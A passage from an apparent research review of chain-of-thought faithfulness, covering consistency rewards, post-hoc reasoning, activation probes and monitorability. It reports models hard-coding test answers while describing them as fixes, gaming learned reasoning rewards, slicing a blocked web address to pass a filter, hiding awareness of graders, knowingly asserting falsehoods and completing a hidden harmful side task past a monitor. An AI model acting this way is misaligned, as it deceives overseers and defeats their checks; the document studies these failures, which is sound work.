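| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

The reported loss is the difference between the second and fourth rows, 13.7 points for MiMo and 10.5 for Olmo. It appeared only when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. Reinforcement learning alone lowered MiMo's score by just 0.6 points, though that comparison is less precise because fewer questions qualified for the test.

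Han and colleagues write that faithfulness can fall "even when accuracy is maintained", but don't give accuracy figures alongside these scores.

The score also combines consistency with the effect of the planted argument, so the drop doesn't show which of the two changed. A model that explains the flaw and returns to its original answer still fails, so scores could fall if reinforcement learning made the models better at recovering from bad arguments.

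Han and colleagues instead attribute the inconsistency to the reward, which covers format and correctness but not coherence. They also scored outputs from four DeepSeek models with a published formula for rewarding step-by-step reasoning. Inconsistent outputs averaged 0.67 and consistent ones 0.63, so even a reward aimed at the reasoning didn't favour consistent outputs.

Basu and Chakraborty reach almost the opposite conclusion. In their tests, o4-mini and two DeepSeek-R1 models depended most on individual reasoning steps, and they call reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks the strongest predictor of faithfulness in their sample. But the two DeepSeek models are distilled versions, which learned by imitating the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning. Basu and Chakraborty also use Grok-4's reasoning mode as a contrasting example without such training, but its developer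 hasn't disclosed how it was trained. They classified it by its behaviour, which makes their argument partly circular.

### Adding a reward for agreement

*CORA* adds a second reward, for consistency. A small text classifier takes the question, trace and answer, and estimates the probability that the trace supports the answer. The classifier was trained on GPT-5's labels and matched them on 87% of held-out examples, but on only 81% of those from maths problems.

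Simply adding this score to the correctness reward causes a problem late in training. By then, most responses to a question may be correct, so differences in consistency dominate the update. The method therefore compares the responses to each question separately on the two rewards:

advantage = α × task advantage + β × consistency advantage

Each part is an ordinary GRPO advantage with its own mean and standard deviation. The task reward covers correctness and format. α and β set the weights. The table shows inconsistency rates after ordinary reinforcement learning and after training with the extra reward.

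| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (spatial) | 17.8% → 12.4% | 9.6% → 8.6% | 10.4% → 9.1% | 8.1% → 7.4% |
| MathVision | 47.0% → 54.8% | 10.8% → 9.7% | 25.5% → 25.0% | 15.8% → 8.3% |
| MathVista | 74.9% → 55.5% | 16.1% → 15.3% | 10.1% → 15.1% | 9.9% → 6.5% |
| PuzzleVQA | 100% → 99.9% | 30.2% → 5.0% | 32.7% → 24.1% | 16.3% → 3.4% |
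| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 96.6% → 99.1% | 16.5% → 5.3% | 31.5% → 30.4% | 12.5% → 2.5% |

Inconsistency fell in 17 of the 20 comparisons, and it fell most for the two 7B models on puzzles. The MathVision figures are doubtful because another breakdown of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses implies a fall from 61% to 31%.

Accuracy rose in 15 of the 20 comparisons. *CORA* attributes this to more reliable reasoning, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest model's accuracy on PuzzleVQA rose from 51% to 63% while almost all its responses remained inconsistent.

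Greater consistency can also come with lower accuracy. Adding the two rewards together reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's inconsistency to about 0.5% on MathVista and PuzzleVQA, but the model was less accurate on all five benchmarks than with separate comparisons. Replacing the classifier with GPT-4o-mini reduced mismatches on CVBench but increased wrong answers with matching traces from 19.0% to 22.1% of responses.

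Zhao and colleagues also restored agreement by rewarding it. Separately, they added accurate and misleading captions and openings to the training questions, which made the model more robust to misleading captions but didn't stop the drift. Combining the two methods made training unstable and risked the model falling back on shortcuts.

### Did the answer change, or the trace?

A model can earn a reward for agreement by changing either its reasoning or its output. Suppose a model often plans to end its harbour poems on a gull but ends them on a lamp, because a sample poem in the prompt ends on one. It could learn to follow its plans, or it could learn to plan a lamp whenever it was going to write one anyway. The second change would raise the consistency rate without giving the plan any more influence over the poem.

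Over many rounds of training, the model learns to write traces that predict its usual outputs. It still writes each trace before the output and doesn't revise it afterward.

Rewarding correctness as well as consistency can make it easier for a model to change its trace to match its answer than the reverse. In most of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mismatches on PuzzleVQA, the answer was right and the trace was wrong. Changing the answer to match the trace would have lost the reward for correctness, whereas changing the trace earned both rewards.

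The results fit this account. The extra reward cut the model's inconsistency on PuzzleVQA by 13 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only half a point. Correct answers with matching traces increased from 62.6% to 73.6% of responses, while those with mismatched traces fell from 12.9% to 2.9%. The answers seem to have changed much less than the traces. However, the model would produce the same figures if it had learned to reason correctly and then relied on that reasoning.

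For example, before the extra reward, the model reasoned that the traffic cone was farther away than the trailer because it looked smaller. Afterwards, it still described the cone as smaller but concluded that its size and position suggested it was closer. The trace now matched the answer, but the reasoning about size was no more convincing.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing "cone" to "trailer" throughout the trace, before and after training, and comparing the effect with that of a harmless paraphrase. If agreement rose but the edit changed no more answers after training than before, the model would have learned to write traces that better match its answers without relying on them more. *CORA* doesn't include such a test. The same doubt applies to the driving model's gains with Pinocchio and to the improved consistency of the model that wrote the cat poem.

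### Learning from explanations written for a known answer

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, trained models to judge whether a picture makes a message such as "Make coffee at home" persuasive. Larger models wrote the training explanations after seeing the correct label. In some prompts, the researchers asked them to include evidence against persuasiveness, and in others to focus on either the whole scene or particular details. Four smaller models then learned to write an explanation followed by a decision.

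The teachers' explanations were therefore post-hoc by design. These explanations matched the labels almost perfectly, so the smaller models had very consistent examples to imitate. GPT-5 judged whether each decision followed from its explanation. On average, the trained models were about 9 percentage points more consistent than the same models without training, and about 7 points more than models whose training rewarded only the answer.

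Lee and colleagues then tested whether the evidence in an explanation had affected the decision. GPT-5 wrote instructions for weakening that evidence in the picture, and an image editor carried them out. If the explanation relied on a coffee machine, for example, the edit might make the machine less prominent. The response passed if the model was less confident in its original decision after the edit.

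The untrained models passed this sensitivity test most often, so although training raised consistency, it made decisions less sensitive to the stated evidence. The drop in sensitivity was clearest for the LLaVA model. Lee and colleagues suggest that the smaller models learned from their teachers to list minor details alongside important ones.

This gives some support to the objection to rewarding agreement, but doesn't test it directly. The researchers edited the picture and not the explanation, so a decision could have depended on the explanation's words even if the coffee machine in the picture mattered little. Human annotators judged only about 75% of the edits successful.

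### Rewarding good reasoning about code

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, rewarded a code-writing model for the quality of its reasoning. A separate reward model scored the trace for factual accuracy, logical rigour and coherence, and the score counted only if the program passed every test:

reward = format + correctness + [program passes] × reasoning score

Fan and colleagues call this "consistency-gated", but the reward doesn't check whether the code carries out the reasoning, because the reward model is given the problem and the trace, not the program. If a trace contained a sound plan to sort a list and the program solved the problem without sorting, both could earn the full reward.

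Fan and colleagues did check for agreement when they built a benchmark for reward models. They used GPT-4o to discard examples in which the code didn't implement the plan, and two of the researchers reviewed the rest. The team had noticed sound plans whose code failed because of a missing import, and flawed plans whose code passed the tests by luck.

Average performance across several coding benchmarks rose from 50.4% to 54.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 58.5% when the reward included the reasoning score. When the score also counted for failed programs, it rose almost to its maximum within 50 training steps while coding performance stagnated. The model had learned to get high reasoning scores without writing better code, which is a risk with any learned reward for agreement between reasoning and output.

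### Making the model learn through its trace

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* leaves the reward alone and changes how the model learns from it. The aim is to weaken the direct route from prompt to answer and strengthen the one through the trace. The model writes its responses normally, and the four methods apply only when its weights are updated:

- **Update mask:** The answer can't draw directly on the prompt during the update, so its information has to come through the trace.
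- **Gradient mask:** The answer can still draw on the prompt, but the update doesn't directly reinforce that connection.
- **CoT Gradient:** Only the trace's positions contribute directly to the changes in the weights.
- **FACT:** Small disruptions to the model's internal representation of the prompt make it less reliable as a shortcut.

In the coding experiment, Gemma models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters received a faulty program and a set of visible tests, and were rewarded for passing the tests. A model could repair the program or write a lookup table that returns the expected result for each test input but fails on new inputs.

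The 4B model learned to cheat under every training method. It passed nearly all the visible tests, but its success on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. After ordinary reinforcement learning, its traces almost never revealed the lookup table and instead contained general remarks about bugs and special cases. Gradient mask did no better. After training with CoT Gradient, nearly all traces for cheating programs disclosed the cheat, according to a model judge. Update mask and FACT also raised disclosure considerably, though less steadily. The 12B model showed the same pattern.

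The main count of disclosures covered traces that contained the lookup code itself, whether or not they admitted to cheating. In one published example, the trace described the table as a "corrected version" of the program. A supervisor who read the code could spot the cheating, but the stated purpose was still misleading.

The researchers also measured how sensitive the final answer was to small changes in the internal representations of the prompt and the trace. The methods that increased disclosure generally made the answer depend more on the trace. To validate this measure, the researchers had checked that it ranked two models in the expected order. This is limited evidence, because a random measure would get the order right half the time.

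A separate arithmetic experiment included a more direct test. The prompt contained a hint that was right 75% of the time, and the researchers changed the hinted number in either the prompt or the trace. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the number in the prompt increasingly influenced the answer more than the number in the trace. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the number in the trace had a similar or greater influence. Among these remedies, this is the best evidence that training made the answer depend more on the trace, although the model had only 1 billion parameters.

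CoT Gradient also affected a model that had trained on maths without any hints. The model followed wrong hints about as often as one with ordinary training, but it kept acknowledging them in its traces, while the other model came to do so less often. About 90% of the CoT Gradient model's traces mentioned the hint at least implicitly. If a trace counted whenever the hinted number appeared, as in the arithmetic experiment, it could qualify just by stating the answer.

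### Which studies measured agreement and dependence?

| Study | Agreement or disclosure | Whether the output depended on the stated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| *CORA* | Measured | Not measured |
| Zhao and colleagues | Measured, under the name "faithfulness" | Not measured directly, though they altered traces to test accuracy |
| Lee and colleagues | Measured | Measured indirectly, by editing the evidence in the picture |
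| Fan and colleagues | Checked for a benchmark, not for the trained model | Not measured |
| *Faithfulness as Information Flow* | Measured as disclosure of hints and lookup tables | Measured |
| Han and colleagues | Combined with influence in the main score | Combined with consistency in the main score |

Basu and Chakraborty propose training a model to make its answers depend on its stated reasoning. Their method deletes a random step from the trace, then rewards the model if its answer changes and penalizes it if the answer stays the same. They tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 maths problems, but didn't measure whether its answers depended on more of the steps after training.

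The reward also penalizes a model for filling in a missing step or having a second valid argument, though both are useful. A model could also get the reward by giving erratic answers whenever its reasoning looked incomplete.

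## What does a match reveal about hidden or after-the-fact reasoning?

Training can raise a consistency rate by teaching a model to write traces that fit whatever it was going to produce anyway. A match between a plan and a poem may then reveal very little about how the model produced the poem. A match is weaker evidence that the trace influenced the output if traces often match even when they had no influence.

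### Four combinations

A trace can agree or disagree with the output, and it can be faithful or unfaithful. In these invented examples, a model has to write the ending of a poem about a harbour, and the prompt includes a sample poem that ends on a lamp.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | The model compares a gull with a lamp in its trace, picks the gull for the reason it gives, and ends on the gull. | The model had settled on the lamp before the trace began. The trace compares the two as if the choice were open, then picks the lamp. |
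| **Inconsistent** | The plan is to end on three gulls. The model works from the plan but miscounts and writes four. | The trace rejects the sample's ending as too gloomy and picks the gull. The poem copies the sample and ends on the lamp. |

A reader with only the text can tell which row a poem belongs in, but not which column.

### How much a match changes the odds

Suppose a model writes 100 poems for different prompts. For 60, it works out the ending in the trace and then writes the poem to follow that plan, and the poem matches the trace 95% of the time. For the other 40, it has already chosen the ending and uses the trace only to justify it. These match 97% of the time, because describing a choice already made is a little easier than carrying out a new one.

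| | Match | Mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace produced the ending | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| The model had settled on the ending beforehand | 38.8 | 1.2 | 40 |
| All poems | 95.8 | 4.2 | 100 |

The consistency rate is 95.8%. Before a reader checks a particular poem, the probability that its trace produced the ending is 60%. A match lowers that probability slightly, to 57 ÷ 95.8, or 59.5%, so it provides almost no evidence. A mismatch raises it to 3 ÷ 4.2, or 71%, because the model was trying to follow most of the plans it broke in this example.

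The general rule is:

odds after a match = odds before × (match rate when the trace produced the output ÷ match rate when it didn't)

Here a match changes the odds only slightly, from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.95 ÷ 0.97, or 1.47. A high consistency rate doesn't help distinguish the two groups if both match about equally often. If the endings settled beforehand had matched only half the time, a match would have raised the probability from 60% to 74%. Researchers can't calculate either group's match rate from the texts alone, because they can't tell which poems belong in which group.

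The example also treats each poem as a single decision. A model is unlikely to choose every line before it starts reasoning, but it could choose the ending first and use the trace to work out the rest. The calculation therefore applies to one stated intention at a time.

### Reasons rewritten to fit

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) simulated groups of AI agents, usually 12, that had to escalate or dismiss a security alert. All the agents ran on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote its answer and then a one-sentence reason. The researchers determined each agent's action separately from its written answer, by calculating how likely the model was to choose each action and drawing one at random with those odds. An agent that leaned slightly towards escalating could therefore write "escalate", give a reason, and have "dismiss" recorded as its action.

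When the reason contradicted the action, the software discarded the reason. If another agent was going to see it, the software asked the model for a new reason that fitted the action. This is what happened to 92,874 decisions with visible reasons:

| Outcome | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| The original reason fitted the action | 72.8% |
| The model wrote a new reason to fit the action | 11.0% |
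| No reason remained | 16.2% |

Reasons that didn't match the action had been removed, so a check of the finished records that skipped the empty ones would find 100% consistency, although only 72.8% of the original reasons matched. About 13% of the remaining reasons defended an action chosen by the random draw, so they can't have been why the agent took it.

Magistrali and Shani disclose all this and call the rewritten reasons post-hoc justifications, but an auditor who received only the finished records could not tell which reasons had been rewritten. Even the original reasons came after the answer, so they were explanations rather than reasoning traces.

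### Why an output might not match

The contradictions in that study came from a random draw, not from deception or a lack of skill, but other mismatches have other causes. If a model plans an unrhymed poem in its trace and then writes one that rhymes, there are several possible explanations. The model may be unable to avoid rhyme, just as BAGEL often couldn't draw the right number of objects. It may have sampled one unlikely word that rhymed and continued from there. The instruction not to rhyme may have been lost, as the ends of plans were when they didn't fit into SDXL's text encoder. The model may have switched to rhyme after the trace ended, or it may have intended to rhyme all along and concealed it.

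A researcher can tell these causes apart by running four tests in order, each of which separates one cause from those that remain.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the poem 20 times from the same trace | Most versions don't rhyme | Random sampling |
| Put "no rhyme" in the user's prompt | The poems still rhyme | Inability |
| Restore the prompt and repeat "no rhyme" at the very end of the trace | The poems stop rhyming | Lost instruction |
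| Look for signs of rhyme in the model's internal state at the end of the trace | There are none until the poem is under way | Late change of mind |
| The same test | The signs are already there | Possibly concealment |

A change of mind can begin with one randomly chosen word, and if it happens in only one poem out of 20, there may be no real difference between a change of mind and chance. An early sign of rhyme isn't enough to show concealment, because the model may just have a strong habit of rhyming. To test for concealment, a researcher could tell the model that nobody will read its trace and see whether the plan changes.

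Some models state in their reasoning trace that they will assert something they believe is false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the September report on the company's tests of that model, describes a test where instructions push the model to do this. Mythos 5.1 sometimes recognised in its trace that a claim was false, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked, but made it anyway because it judged the response to be low-harm. The output contradicts the belief in the trace but follows the decision, so a judge could reasonably call it either a match or a mismatch. The output was misleading, but a supervisor who read the trace would have known that the model was about to make a claim it believed was false.

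Researchers can also cause a mismatch by changing the model's internal representations. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes experiments that weakened the model's representation of being tested. In the transcripts where this had the largest effects, the model often noted a problem with a request in its trace, but its output went ahead anyway or omitted the problem. Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test may help the model act on its concerns more than it helps the model notice them.

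### Reading the answer before the trace reaches it

The last test in the table uses activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes each token. Researchers with access to activations can train a probe, a small program that uses them to predict an aspect of the model's behaviour.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simple version for questions with yes-or-no answers. The researchers record the activations x at the last token before the reasoning starts. They average them separately for the questions the model goes on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtract one average from the other:

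w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

A new question's score is the cosine similarity between x and w, which measures how closely their directions align. If questions the model goes on to answer "yes" reliably score higher, the activations contained information about the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined whole reasoning traces from two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Simple probes did little better than guessing, so they used a probe that combines activations from many tokens. They compared it with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same partial trace and could decline to name an answer. The questions came from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems.

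On MMLU, the probe could usually identify the final answer near the start of a trace, long before the monitor could. On GPQA, both started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the two accuracies rose over a trace, with zero meaning that they rose at the same rate.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

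In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1 (41%), the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", it was over 90% from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. This trace would probably pass a consistency check as easily as one in which the reasoning had decided the answer.

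A confident probe doesn't prove that the model has settled on an answer. On one question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in one option. The model then considered the difference between two versions of the language, and both the trace and the probe switched to another option. A model could also use a trace to check an answer it already favours, which is useful even if the answer doesn't change. On MMLU the checks seem to have mattered little, because stopping as soon as the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

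In Boppana and colleagues' data, backtracking and sudden realisations made up 4.5% of steps in the less confident traces and 2.0% in those where confidence never fell below 90%. This difference is less clear-cut than their claim that such moments, which they take as signs of genuine reasoning, occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. A "wait, let me reconsider" is therefore weak evidence that the answer was still undecided.

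Probes show only that the information is present. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) also altered it. They studied whether a model decides to call a tool, such as a search engine, and could sometimes read the decision before the first word of reasoning. Pushing the activations towards the opposite decision changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. When the decision flipped, the model often justified the new one in its trace instead of resisting it, even though the researchers had caused the change. However, if the push continued while the model was writing, it may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the decision.

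These experiments involve choices between a few options, while a poem has no fixed set of options. But resampling can narrow down when a model settled on one feature of a poem, such as its ending. Before the trace begins, the model's internal state depends only on the prompt, so it is essentially the same on every attempt. If 200 poems from one prompt have different endings, the prompt alone didn't fix the ending. The researcher can then cut one trace at several points and generate many poems from each. If 95% of the poems generated from the trace's first two sentences end on a lamp, but the original trace goes on comparing lamps with gulls, most of that comparison is probably post-hoc. Boppana and colleagues note that resampling takes a lot of compute for large models and long traces.

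### Test awareness that the trace leaves out

Anthropic's system cards compare traces with a different kind of readout. A natural language autoencoder translates a model's activations at one token into a short description in words. These are three of the published cases:

| Situation | What the model wrote | What the readout described |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 split a web address into pieces after a filter had blocked it | It was checking whether the network was reachable | A trick to get past the filter |
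| Claude Mythos 5 stopped partway through a harmful text that someone had started for it | A refusal, with no mention of a test | A user testing whether it would comply |
| An early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 supported a dependent user over many simulated months | Sensible advice, with no mention of grading | An exercise that someone would score |

The September card also describes cases in which the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the readout suggested it had already decided to. The reasoning in such a case could still match the action perfectly. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happens, and it selected the cases from transcripts its monitoring had already flagged.

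The June card reports broader measurements from coding exercises used in training, though for a somewhat different version of Mythos 5. The readouts often indicated that the model was aware of a grader, but the model almost never mentioned this. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged far fewer cases than the readouts did. A second-hand summary by Digital Applied (2026) reports hidden awareness in about 24% of episodes in the exercises most open to exploitation, including 6% in which the model was considering how to exploit the grader.

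An unspoken thought about a grader makes a trace unfaithful only if it affects the output, and here it seems to have had some effect. When Anthropic weakened the model's internal representation of a grader, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls or announced that it had followed instructions, though the code itself changed little. This resembles the omitted cues in planted-cue tests, but here no one had planted a cue.

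The readouts aren't a reliable record of a model's thoughts either. Anthropic warns that they can contain invented details, and that they may show only that the model associates an idea with the situation, not that it is acting on that idea. Claude models also did much of the searching and grading, so they may share blind spots with the model under study. Anthropic's three measures of test awareness (probes, readouts and asking the model afterwards) correlated only weakly with one another and with what the model mentioned unprompted.

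A model's failure to mention a test in its trace is still poor evidence that it is unaware of the test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on an earlier system card, reports that Anthropic's intervention on that model made it mention tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them.

### Can people spot an unfaithful trace by reading it?

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, tried to judge from the text whether individual traces were faithful. They acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, so two annotators looked for surface signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. They labelled about a third of the traces unfaithful, in a sample from four models answering questions on logic, maths, biology and common misconceptions.

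| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Annotators labelled 52% of traces with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with correct answers. Traces that lead to mistakes may really be less faithful, but gaps in an argument are also easier to notice when the conclusion is wrong.

Shen and colleagues classed about 42% of the unfaithful traces as post-hoc reasoning, but annotators can't tell from the text whether a model had chosen its answer beforehand. In the trace about "New World Order", the model went carefully through every option, so an annotator would have had little reason to suspect post-hoc reasoning.

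The labels and the activations also show opposite trends with difficulty. On logic questions, annotators labelled 18% of traces unfaithful for easy problems and 38% for hard ones, whereas Boppana and colleagues found more post-hoc reasoning on easy questions. The models and questions differ, and so does what was measured. Most of the unfaithful labels were for reasoning with gaps or irrelevant steps, which hard problems are more likely to produce.

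Agreement between the annotators was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81 to 0.97. But they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, so the kappa reflects the consensus they reached rather than how often two people reading independently would agree. It also doesn't measure whether they were right.

This matters for the benchmark's main use, comparing methods of detecting unfaithful traces. Model judges mostly did best. On logic questions answered by a Llama model, one judge had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 77.7 out of 100, compared with 47.9 for the test that adds mistakes to the trace. But the judge had an advantage because it worked from the text, as the annotators did. If an experiment correctly showed that an answer didn't depend on its trace, but the annotators had found the trace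 convincing, the benchmark would count the experiment as wrong.

### Summaries, dense traces and unwritten reasoning

This is harder when the visible reasoning is only a summary. Suppose a trace contains twenty declared intentions, the output breaks two of them, and the summary keeps five of the twenty at random. The chance that the summary includes at least one broken intention is about 45%, so it would show no mismatch in more than half of such cases. Summaries can also cause errors in the other direction. For example, Gemini's short summaries may have looked perfunctory to Santano's judge.

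Outsiders who see only a summary of the reasoning also can't run most experiments on the trace. Editing the summary can't change the output, because the model doesn't work from it, and outsiders can't cut the real trace short or resample from the middle of it. They can still change the prompt to plant cues or test the stated reasons.

Full traces may also be getting harder to read. Anthropic describes the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. A dense trace can still be faithful, but a note such as "lamp/gull, cf. st. 2" could record either a decision or a rejected idea. Under Anwar and colleagues' method, a judge lowers the consistency rate by marking the note as undetermined and raises it by guessing the meaning from the poem. A difference in consistency between two generations of a model may therefore come from how readable their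 traces are. Reporting undetermined cases separately would help to show this.

Some reasoning never appears in the trace. In a test in Anthropic's September card, Claude Mythos 5.1 had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a monitoring model suspicious. It succeeded in about 25% of attempts when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning and in 16% to 17% when it could, so seeing the trace helped the monitor somewhat. But Mythos 5.1 wrote very little reasoning even at the highest effort setting, and did about as well with reasoning switched off. Anthropic had searched for the instructions that made the model stealthiest, so these rates don't describe its ordinary behaviour. Still, a trace that short could match the ordinary task exactly and contain almost nothing about the harmful one.
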